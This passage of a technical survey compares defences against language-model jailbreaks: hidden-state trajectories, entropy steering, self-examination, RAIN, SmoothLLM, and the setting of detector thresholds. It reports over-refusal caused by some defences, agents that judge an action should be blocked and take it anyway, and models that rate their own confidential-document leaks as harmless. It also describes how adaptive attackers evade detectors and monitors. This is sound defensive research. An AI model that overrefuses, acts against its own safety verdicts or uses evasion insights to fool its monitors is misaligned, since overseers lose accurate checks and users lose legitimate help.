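A defender still needs examples of attacks to use TrajGuard. Liu and colleagues describe it as training-free, but they used a separate set of jailbreaks to choose the eight layers. They built the reference regions from instructions rather than answers, because models refuse many harmful requests, which makes harmful answers hard to collect. TrajGuard therefore assumes that writing harmful text puts the model in a similar state to reading a harmful request. A harmless answer about crime might also put the model in that state, so the method needs a judge.

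The tests used twelve attacks built from 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate. GPT-4o classified the answers as harmful or harmless.

| Target model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

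The paper summarises these results as a 95% detection rate, but 95% is the share of attacks that failed for any reason, including the model's own refusals. The undefended models score 35% by the same measure. The comparison with the two guard models is also uneven, because they were given only the prompts while TrajGuard had access to the answers. Its results may be due as much to this access as to its use of hidden states.

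The most difficult attacks were ciphers and DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction. TrajGuard lowered the average success rate of ciphers from 29% to 14% and that of DeepInception from 78% to 14%. Llama Guard 3 stopped none of the cipher attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the target model decoding the request, which reveals the request's meaning in the hidden states.

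On Vicuna, TrajGuard flagged none of 200 ordinary instructions. Vicuna already refused 37% of the harmless XSTest prompts without a defence, and TrajGuard raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points. The judge, which ran about once for every two XSTest prompts, prevented many false positives. Without it, TrajGuard raised the false positive rate on the two sets together by 18.4 points instead of 1.

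TrajGuard added an average of 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3. Computing the distances took only 0.8 milliseconds per answer, so the judge accounts for nearly all of the delay. Running the judge every 40 tokens, without the hidden-state score, gave the same false positive rate but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. That comparison didn't include attacks, so it shows that the score saves time, but not that it catches anything the judge alone would miss.

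The three-token rule is a compromise between missed attacks and false positives. Liu and colleagues found that calling the judge after a single high score reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna from 5% to 2%, but increased the rise in false positives from 1.5 to 8.9 percentage points. Waiting for five high scores let 10% of attacks succeed.

### Entropy and the next token

A program can also track how uncertain the model is at each step by computing entropy, the expected surprisal of the next token:

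H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Perplexity depends on which tokens appear, whereas entropy depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 99% and divide the rest equally among 100 other tokens. The entropy is only about 0.1 nats. If one of those 100 tokens comes next, its surprisal is 9.2 nats, and perplexity rises sharply even though the model was almost certain. After "My lucky number is", 100 numbers might each have a probability of 1%, and the entropy is 4.6 nats whichever number follows. When the model samples its own answer, its average surprisal tends towards its average entropy, so the two measures differ most on text the model did not generate.

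The average entropy of a prompt is an unreliable sign of harm. *What Intermediate Layers Know* computed entropy inside the model by applying the final output step to hidden states from earlier layers. About two thirds of the way through the layers, average entropy separated AdvBench requests from ordinary chat prompts with an AUC of 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.89 on Qwen3-8B and 0.62 on Gemma-7B. Whether entropy rose or fell from one token to the next was a better signal on all three models. On Llama and Qwen, entropy fell more often in harmful prompts, and the share of falls gave AUCs of 0.97 and 0.94. On Gemma, entropy rose more often in harmful prompts, with an AUC of 0.74.

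The harmful prompts in that test were mostly plain requests, although the paper calls them jailbreaks. When harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones replaced the ordinary chat prompts, the average AUC fell to between 0.35 and 0.44, worse than guessing. The paper concludes that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether its meaning is harmful. It didn't test entropy while the model was answering.

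### TERM: changing the layer updates

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy of attention weights instead of next-token predictions. In each layer, several attention heads weight earlier tokens to determine how much information to take from each. Each head's weights add up to 1, so they also have an entropy, which TERM scales to run from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to 1, when the weight is spread evenly. This entropy measures how widely the model draws on the earlier text, which is only loosely related to its uncertainty about the next word.

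TERM first averages the attention entropy over the last part of the prompt, in one chosen layer. During the answer, it computes the same average over the most recent tokens and subtracts the prompt's value and a small margin. It divides the difference by its recent typical size and converts the result to an activation ηₜ between 0 and 1. A running score then accumulates the activations:

Cₜ = ρ · Cₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) · ηₜ

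Here ρ determines how slowly the influence of earlier tokens on the score fades. Because of the division, a small but steady rise in entropy can eventually produce as strong a response as a large one, so the margin largely determines which rises affect the response.

There is no flag or judge. The score directly changes what the chosen layer does. A layer normally adds an update to each hidden state it receives, and TERM multiplies that update by

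ω = 1 − β · C

with −1 as the lowest permitted value. Suppose one number in a hidden state is 5 and the layer would add 2, giving 7. If β is 2 and C is 0.25, ω is 0.5 and the result is 6. If C rises to 0.75, ω is −0.5 and the result is 4, so the layer now pushes the number the opposite way. TERM changes only the most recent token positions, and the later layers run as usual. Most steering methods push hidden states in a direction computed beforehand, whereas TERM only rescales or reverses the model's own update.

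The table shows the share of attacks that failed, averaged over seven kinds of attack, and the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that each model refused. The first three rows list the main test models.

| Model | Attacks failed, without TERM | With TERM | Harmless refused, without TERM | With TERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 97% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 98% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
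| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 89% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 43% | 63% | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45% | 87% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 68% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73% | 79% | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 85% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95% | 96% | 7.8% | 7.7% |

The large improvements on the main models mostly did not carry over to the others. On Qwen3-8B, 86% of ReNeLLM attacks still succeeded with TERM. On the main models, ordinary answers were about as good as before, and a judge preferred TERM's answers in 49% to 52% of direct comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B kept 94% of its speed.

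The reversal is essential. When Dang and colleagues let TERM shrink updates but not reverse them, only 42% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B failed, barely more than with no defence. When they removed the prompt's own baseline, 94% of attacks failed, but the model refused 78% of the sensitive harmless prompts. Removing the accumulation had a similar effect, and the model refused 83% of those prompts. These results support measuring entropy relative to the prompt and reacting only to lasting changes.

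It is less clear why reversing an update leads to a refusal rather than nonsense. On Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states of prompts with GCG suffixes moved towards the refusal direction, while those of harmless XSTest prompts moved away from it. This is consistent with the results, but it doesn't explain why a spread of attention would be a sign of harm.

### Following a prompt through the layers

A trajectory can also run across layers instead of tokens. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* follows the last token of the prompt from the first layer to the last, before the model begins its answer.

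The defender stores the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer. For a new prompt, the program ranks all 1,600 by distance at each layer and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones, which gives one number per layer. The average is 5.5 if those ten are the closest prompts overall, and at least 205.5 if 200 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one. A harmless prompt usually has low numbers throughout, while a jailbreak tends to lie near harmful prompts in the middle layers and move towards harmless ones in the deeper layers. An anomaly detector trained only on the number sequences of harmless prompts flags unusual sequences, so it needs no jailbreak examples.

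The method's average AUC across ten attacks was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models. It had the highest AUC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack when compared with seven other detectors, including Gradient Cuff and GradSafe. On Llama-2, with a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of GCG attacks and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words.

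The last figure probably overstates how well the method works. The stored prompts and the test data both include harmful requests from AdvBench and prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse, although the paper describes them as coming from different datasets. A service whose users ask other kinds of sensitive questions might see more false positives.

The paper also tested attackers who knew about each detector and optimised suffixes against it. Against this method, 17% of attempts on Llama-2 and 13% on Vicuna got a harmful answer without being detected. The averages for four other detectors were 60% and 88%. Ranks change in jumps, so attackers have no gradient to follow and had to optimise a substitute, such as the distance to the stored harmless prompts. Attackers with a better substitute might evade the detector more often.

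### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far write one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blank positions, called masks, where the answer will go. It fills in many of them at once and refines the text over several rounds. Every blank position has a hidden state from the start, so a detector can examine the answer's hidden states before the model writes any of it.

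Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested this with a detector called ReFuse. It uses two linear classifiers trained on 2,048 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. One classifier uses the average hidden state of the prompt, and the other uses the average over the blank answer positions. ReFuse flags the request if a weighted average of their two scores reaches a threshold.

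Each classifier catches some attacks that the other misses. On the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, an attack called DIJA mixes masks into the prompt so that the model fills in the harmful parts. It succeeded 63% of the time against the prompt classifier and 6% against the answer classifier. Another attack, PAIR, succeeded 2% of the time against the prompt classifier and 30% against the answer classifier. Over nine sets of harmful prompts, the average success rate was 63% with no defence, about 11% to 12% with either classifier alone, and 3.3% with ReFuse. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 12.2% to 15.6%.

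The results were weaker on another diffusion model, Dream-7B. ReFuse lowered the average attack success rate from 44% to 13%, but ReNeLLM still succeeded 87% of the time. On LLaDA-8B, PAIR succeeded on 11% of its goals after nine rounds when it received the detector's score as feedback, compared with 0.6% in the ordinary test. The detector adds one pass over the prompt, which is little computation compared with the many rounds of generation.

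### How much text appears before a stop

For most types of attack, TrajGuard stopped the attack after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, or about 14 to 25 English words. For DeepInception, the average was 86 tokens, or about 65 words.

The first words of an answer are often harmless. In one example from Liu and colleagues, TrajGuard stopped Llama-2 just after the sixteenth token, when it had only begun to introduce a tutorial on manipulating people. But 18 tokens are enough to name a chemical or give a short command. The tests also typically limited answers to 128 tokens, so they provide little evidence about harmful material that appears after several paragraphs.

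Users may see harmful text before the detector flags it, because many chat services show each token as soon as the model produces it. Removing the text after a flag doesn't help if the user has already read or copied it. A service could instead hold back the latest tokens and release them only after the detector has scored the text that follows. The unprotected Llama-3.1-8B in the TERM tests wrote about 48 tokens per second. At that speed, holding back 33 tokens would delay the display by about 0.7 seconds, and 86 tokens by 1.8 seconds. The buffer has to cover the tokens from the first harmful one to the stop, which may be fewer than the tokens since the answer began. Because the published figures are averages, some attacks would still produce more harmful tokens before the stop than a buffer of that size could hold.

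TERM doesn't stop the answer, but its score starts at zero, so it changes the first few tokens less than later ones. Holding back text would be less useful with TERM, because it doesn't identify when the answer became unsafe.

### New models and topics

Reference regions are specific to one model, because another model represents the same text with different numbers. For each new model, a defender has to rerun all the reference prompts, choose the layers and set a new threshold, which takes little computation compared with training. TrajGuard worked on Qwen3-32B after this procedure, with an average attack success rate of 5%, though there is no undefended rate for comparison. (The paper prints 0.05%, but its table gives the rates as fractions, and with 100 requests per attack the lowest possible rate above zero for any one attack is 1%.)

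Closely related models may be able to share a detector. When Hazimeh and colleagues moved their classifiers from LLaDA-8B to LLaDA 1.5, a version with some further training, the average attack success rate was 2.6%, compared with 4.0% for classifiers trained on LLaDA 1.5 itself. Classifiers moved from LLaDA 1.5 to LLaDA-8B did slightly worse than those trained on LLaDA-8B, with 4.3% against 3.3%. These results are encouraging for routine model updates, but they provide no evidence about transfer to a new model family.

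Detection performance also depends on which reference prompts are stored. In tests of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics on Llama-2, the AUC averaged 0.88 across different sources of reference prompts and fell to 0.82 for one pair of sources. Tehabsim and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they changed the reference prompts of a similar detector.

Liu and colleagues warn that TrajGuard may need new reference regions for specialised fields such as medicine and law. Answers to a toxicologist's ordinary questions are full of poisons and doses, so they could stay near the harmful region throughout. The judge might approve each answer, but the score resets after every approval and can then rise again, so a long answer could pause several times. A defender in such a field should include the field's ordinary questions among the harmless references and measure how often they trigger the judge and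 how often the system refuses them.

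## Asking the model to judge its own text

A company with only black-box access to a model can still ask it whether an answer is harmful, or send several altered copies of a prompt and compare the answers. Both approaches require extra calls to the model.

### The original test of self-examination

In self-examination, the target model classifies a request or its own finished answer as harmful or harmless. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) applies this to answers. A program combines the answer with a fixed question about whether the text contains harmful content, and sends both to a fresh instance of the model. If the reply is yes, the program withholds the answer. The fresh instance never receives the user's prompt, so a jailbreak in that prompt can influence it only through the answer.

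The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B. Both models caught 98% of their own harmful answers when the question came after the text. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its harmless answers, and Llama-2 flagged 9%. When the question came first, Llama-2 flagged 42% of its harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet.

Phute and colleagues conclude that the attack success rate fell to virtually zero, but they measured detection on a small and rather easy set. They hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama-2 and included no machine-optimised suffixes because they couldn't get them to work. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) tested text with adversarial suffixes. Self-evaluation stayed accurate on this text, while Llama Guard and commercial moderation services failed, although some attacks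 on the evaluator worked.

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested self-examination against seven kinds of jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. CodeAttack, the most difficult of the seven, presents the request as a programming task.

| Model | Seven attacks, no defence | Seven attacks, self-examination | CodeAttack, no defence | CodeAttack, self-examination |
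| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74% | 25% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 29% | 100% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 7% | 100% | 26% |

### Why judging can be easier than refusing

Models often answer jailbreak prompts that they recognise as harmful when asked to judge them. When Ding and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to judge ReNeLLM prompts, it identified 84% as harmful, but it resisted only 8% when it received them as ordinary requests. Llama-3.1-8B identified every DeepInception prompt as harmful but resisted 34% of them. These recognition rates would be weaker evidence that the models can detect jailbreaks if the models also called many harmless prompts harmful, as Llama-2 did on XSTest.

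One likely reason for the gap is that asking the model whether a text is harmful removes the conflict between following instructions and refusing, because the model can follow the instruction by judging the text. A fresh instance also has no half-written answer to stay consistent with, and a finished answer may state openly what the prompt only hinted at.

Ding and colleagues found matching changes inside three models. Jailbreaks moved the last token's hidden state closer to those of harmless prompts, and adding an instruction to judge the prompt moved it back towards those of harmful ones. They also deleted tokens one at a time to find the 15 that most influenced the output. In Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, the overlap between these tokens and the original harmful request rose from 0.16 when the model was answering to 0.33 when it was judging. This shows that the models use different parts of the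 prompt for the two tasks, but not that this difference causes the gap.

A correct verdict doesn't always change what the model does next. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that when the prompt asked for a safety check first, harmful responses fell below 5% in several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The models acted in line with their verdicts more than 93% of the time. But *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that agents (models that act through software tools) can judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. Interventions that pushed the verdict towards "block" had much less effect on the preferred action.

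The safer design is therefore to have a program enforce the verdict, as in self-examination. Ding and colleagues' own method, SAGE, relies on the model to enforce it. SAGE combines instructions for analysing the request, rules for responding and the user's prompt in a single call. It reduced the average attack success rate to 5% on Gemma-2 and 1% on the other two models. When the researchers removed the rules for responding but kept the analysis, 87% of ReNeLLM and CodeAttack prompts succeeded on Gemma-2, compared with 15% on Llama-3.1.

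SAGE was also faster, taking 4 to 7 seconds per prompt compared with 12 to 27 for self-examination. Self-examination adds only one call with a short reply, but that call can't start until the answer is complete. SAGE can end the exchange with a one-sentence refusal.

### When the text also misleads the judge

When an attack disguises a harmful request, the answer can be disguised too. *SafeAligner*, a paper on a different defence, tested self-examination as a comparison and scored answers from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). On Qwen1.5-7B, self-examination raised the average score for attacks in other languages from 1.00 to 4.20, but the score for attacks in cipher fell from 1.44 to 1.36. On Llama-3-8B, the cipher score rose from 2.98 to 5.00. A plausible explanation is that Qwen, the weaker model, couldn't read a coded answer without the prompt that explained the code.

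This shows a drawback of hiding the prompt from the judge. Anthropic's newer classifiers score the answer together with the prompt, which supplies the missing context but also exposes the judge to the jailbreak's wording.

Style alone can mislead a judge too. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in a storytelling style, which had almost no effect on human judgements. The rewriting raised the share of unsafe answers that three dedicated safety judges missed by 12 to 24 percentage points. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two sources was safer and found that apologetic phrasing could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models weren't consistently harder to mislead. Both studies tested models on text from other sources, but a model judging its own text probably has the same weakness, and a jailbreak prompt can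 specify the style of the answer.

### Self-preference and the wording of the question

Asking a model to judge its text in the same conversation lets serving software reuse computation it has already done, but Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that it also makes the judge more lenient. They compared a model's ratings of an action it had produced in its own turn with its ratings of the same action in a user's message in a new conversation. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

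When a model rated code patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in a follow-up turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In another setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve code containing a vulnerability that a prompt injection had induced. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself.

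Telling the model that it had written the text made little difference. The bias depended on the text appearing in the model's own turn, and was stronger when the model really had written it. More reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably help. Researchers can easily miss the bias in testing, because it often disappears when they supply answers written by another model. Most of these experiments concern code and agents, but the remedy of pasting the answer into a new conversation, as Phute and colleagues did, is simple enough to use for chat too.

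Verdicts also depend on how the defender words the question. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions. The share of answers it labelled harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points, and by up to 20.1 between versions that differed only in surface wording. A defender should therefore measure both error rates again after any change to the question.

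Asking a model to check itself while it answers is even less dependable. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested a prompt that told models to verify that their answers didn't adopt preferences planted in the context. GPT-4o-mini adopted them in 75% of 100 runs with or without the instruction. The paper also reports that the instruction backfired on Claude Sonnet 4, where the rate rose from 70% to 80%, but each condition had only 20 runs, so the difference is two runs.

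### Over-refusal

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested self-examination on the plainly worded questions of XSTest. The table shows the share of unsafe questions each model accepted and the share of safe questions it fully refused.

| Model | Unsafe accepted, no defence | Unsafe accepted, self-examination | Safe refused, no defence | Safe refused, self-examination |
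| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 12.0% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 25.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% | 25.5% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 21.6% |

On these prompts, self-examination did more harm than good for most of the models. The small benefit is a less serious failing than it seems, because a model can accept an unsafe question and still give a harmless answer, which a judge of answers should let through. The extra refusals are harder to justify, though they were rarer on everyday requests, where Llama's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 5.1%.

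Self-Defend, a stricter method in the same comparison, has the model scrutinise the request before answering. With this method, Mistral accepted only 1% of the unsafe questions but refused 81% of the safe ones and 68% of everyday requests.

Studies have found different effects of self-examination on ordinary performance. Ding and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 88% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues found no measurable loss with the same model on GSM8K. School mathematics contains almost nothing that a judge should flag, so the difference probably comes from the wording of the self-examination question or how each program handled unclear verdicts.

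### RAIN: judging unfinished text and rewinding

Self-examination can only accept or reject a whole answer. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, used the model's verdicts to guide the writing. Their method searches through possible continuations, much as a chess program searches through moves:

1. Generate several short continuations of the text so far.
2. Choose one to explore. The program picks the continuation with the highest value of v + 2p · √N / (1 + n). Here v is its average verdict so far, p is the probability the model gives it, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the candidates at that point. If the chosen continuation already has continuations of its own, the program applies the rule again until it reaches one that has none.
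3. Ask the model whether the text up to that point is harmful. "Harmful" scores −1 and "harmless" scores +1. The program asks twice with the answer options A and B swapped, because a model may favour one letter, and averages the scores.
4. Update the average verdict of every continuation on the path. Unexplored alternatives with a similar meaning get a partial update.
5. Sample new continuations of the explored text, rewind to the last confirmed token and search again.
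6. Stop when the most visited candidate has a high enough average or the search reaches its limit. Add that candidate to the answer and start again from there.

Suppose the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The program explores the more likely one first, and the model judges it harmful. Its value is now −1 + 2 × 0.7 × 1/2 = −0.3, while the other's is 0 + 2 × 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.6. The program therefore explores the less likely continuation in the next search.

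RAIN needs more access to the model than self-examination does, because it uses token probabilities and has to continue from partial answers. It also relies on a small separate model, Sentence-BERT, to measure the similarity in step 4.

Li and colleagues mostly tested base models without safety fine-tuning. On sensitive questions, GPT-4 rated 82% of LLaMA 30B's answers harmless with ordinary generation and 97% with RAIN, while helpfulness stayed about the same. Generation took 4.4 times as long with RAIN. Having the model write 500 complete answers and pick the best raised the harmless rate to only 88%, so judging and revising an answer during generation was far more efficient than judging only finished answers.

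RAIN's benefit depends on how accurately the model judges text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA identified harmful text with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and RAIN raised its share of harmless answers only from 64% to 69%. Accuracy rose to 81% for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and 98% for Llama-2 70B. RAIN also protected the larger Vicuna model better against machine-optimised attack suffixes, reducing their success rate from 94% to 19% on Vicuna-33B, compared with 86% to 72% on Vicuna-7B. Li and colleagues make no claim about attackers who adapt to the method.

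### SmoothLLM: a vote across altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes altered copies of a prompt and compares how the model answers each one. Like Gradient Cuff, it perturbs the prompt to see whether the model starts refusing again, but it changes characters instead of embeddings, so it needs only text.

The program makes N copies of the prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each, chosen at random. It picks these characters from the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts. The model answers every copy, and a checking function labels each answer as jailbroken or safe. The program then returns a random answer from the majority side, even if that side is jailbroken.

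Suppose there are ten copies and each has a 0.7 chance of a safe answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least six are safe is

Σ C(10, t) · 0.7ᵗ · 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵗ, for t from 6 to 10

which is 0.200 + 0.267 + 0.233 + 0.121 + 0.028, or about 85%. SmoothLLM treats a five-to-five tie as safe, which adds another 10 points and gives 95%. Voting also amplifies failure, however. If an attack is robust enough that each copy has only a 0.3 chance of a safe answer, the chance of a safe result falls to 15%, worse than with a single copy.

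SmoothLLM is very effective against suffixes that stop working after small changes. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of attempts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama-2. When SmoothLLM used eight or more copies of the prompt with randomly replaced characters, GCG succeeded on fewer than 1% of attempts against either model. Even two copies, with 10% of characters replaced, reduced the rates to 14% and 3%. PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, still succeeded about half as often against Vicuna and GPT-4 as it did without SmoothLLM.

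Changing characters also lowers accuracy on harmless prompts. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 81% to 55%, perhaps because one wrong digit can change a mathematics problem. Using ten copies also requires generating ten full answers and checking each one. SmoothLLM increased Llama-3.1-8B's latency and energy use by more than 400%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces the random character changes with transformations that preserve the prompt's meaning.

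### What the certificate promises

SmoothLLM comes with a certificate, a formula for the probability that the vote returns a safe answer. The certificate assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. The probability α that one copy is safe is then the probability that the random changes to the suffix alter at least k of its characters. Replacing 0.7 with α in the voting formula gives the guarantee.

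Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B and found that it rarely holds. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. For GCG suffixes on Llama-2 with random replacements, they fitted the curve

ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least k changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε.

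In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the program changes 24 characters. The chance that at least six of those changes fall in the suffix is about 98%. With ε set to 5%, each copy is safe with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, and a vote among ten copies then fails less than once in a thousand.

That last figure holds only if every suffix has the same small chance of surviving each set of changes. The fitted curve is an average over many suffixes, though, and a few unusually robust ones could account for most of the remaining successes. Against those, most copies would fail together, and adding more copies would not help. A defender would have to measure ε separately for each suffix to rule this out.

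The certificate also doesn't cover fluent jailbreaks that have no fragile suffix, or harmful answers that the checking function labels safe. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes. Robey and colleagues tested suffixes optimised against an imitation of SmoothLLM and found them no more successful than ordinary ones, but that is an experimental result for one attack and not part of the guarantee.

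## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A defender using perplexity, gradient similarity or probe scores must decide how high a score must be before the system acts. That decision can matter as much as the choice of signal. Tehabsim and colleagues tested Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the detector that follows a prompt through the layers, on Llama-2-7B with two thresholds, each meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The detector caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over twelve families, when the threshold was based on curated instructions, but it also flagged 24% of real users' harmless prompts. It caught 57% when the threshold was based on real users' prompts.

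### Three ways to set a threshold

The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the highest score among a set of reference prompts, as Jain and colleagues did with the perplexity of AdvBench requests. A new prompt from the same source as the n reference prompts has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them. AdvBench has 520 requests, so about 0.2% of similar prompts should exceed the threshold. But the windowed filter flagged 8.9% of AlpacaEval instructions, probably because they vary more than AdvBench's short, uniform requests.

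A single odd reference prompt can also push this threshold far too high. The rule is sound only if the reference prompts closely resemble the traffic, someone has checked them for outliers, and another safeguard handles harmful prompts that score below the threshold.

Alon and Kamfonas instead chose the threshold with the highest F2 on a labelled mix of attacks and harmless prompts. In terms of counts,

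F2 = 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP)

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of harmless prompts flagged. A missed attack therefore counts four times as much as a false alarm. Alon and Kamfonas note that the right weight depends on the cost of each error, the mix of prompts and how well the model refuses by itself.

F2 is calculated from counts, so the best threshold depends on the share of attacks in the data. Suppose a loose threshold catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, while a strict one catches 60% and flags 0.01%. If half the prompts are attacks, the loose threshold has an F2 of 0.92 and the strict one 0.65. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the scores are 0.30 and 0.64, so the strict threshold is better. Maximising F2 is sound when the labelled data has about the same share of attacks as real traffic, and when missing an attack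 is about four times as bad as flagging a harmless prompt.

Kramár and colleagues weighted error rates instead of counts, so their threshold did not depend on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts in the data. They chose the threshold that minimised 50 times the false positive rate plus 5 times the share of attacks missed. The weights then have to reflect how rare attacks are in use. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, these weights make one missed attack count as much as about 100 false alarms.

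A defender can also choose a false positive rate that users will tolerate and set the threshold to produce that rate on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This method is usually best for a public service because it directly limits the harm to ordinary users and requires no guess about future attacks. However, the harmless prompts used to set the threshold have to resemble the real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, a set of curated instructions, the rate on WildChat exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

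A poor match can also make a detector miss attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on prompt-injection detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts from one source. It reports that one detector missed between 14% and 95% of jailbreaks, depending only on which source supplied the harmless prompts.

Measuring a low false positive rate also requires a large sample. With 200 harmless prompts, a 5% threshold depends on only the ten highest scores, and Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that the true rate could reach about 9% by chance. A defender who sees no flags among 3,000 harmless prompts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Some unlabelled traffic is harmful, so a flag rate of 0.1% on such traffic may include many correct flags.

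### How many flags are correct

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if harmful prompts are rare. If a share π of prompts is harmful, and the detector has a detection rate D and a false positive rate F, the share of flags that are correct is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The table assumes one million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones. The first row uses the average false positive rate of Jain and colleagues' windowed filter. The second row uses the share of real traffic that Anthropic's probe-based cascade flagged and treats it as a false positive rate.

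| False positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.9% | 900 | 88,911 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 64% |

A stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internals. They ran them on four models and set the thresholds to flag 1% of real users' harmless prompts. The best combination caught 41.6% of attacks on average. With the same assumed traffic, it would raise 416 correct flags and about 9,990 false ones, so 4% of its flags would be correct.

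### What a false alarm costs

Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what the system does after a flag. If it refuses, every false alarm leaves a user without an answer. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would lose an answer once every 100 days on average. A toxicologist would probably lose answers much more often than someone asking for recipes.

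If a flag only triggers a second check, a false alarm uses some computation and perhaps adds a short delay, so the first threshold can be much looser. In their cascade of two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing. The false positive rate that matters to users is then the rate for the whole cascade.

Logging a flag doesn't affect the user immediately, but it may take up a reviewer's time and reduce the user's privacy. If a person spent one minute on each flag in the table, the first row would take about 1,500 hours and the second about 23. Logging also doesn't stop the harmful answer. It is more useful for finding patterns, such as an account that triggers many flags in a day, and Jain and colleagues suggest using perplexity flags to help identify malicious users.

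### When the detector checks every token

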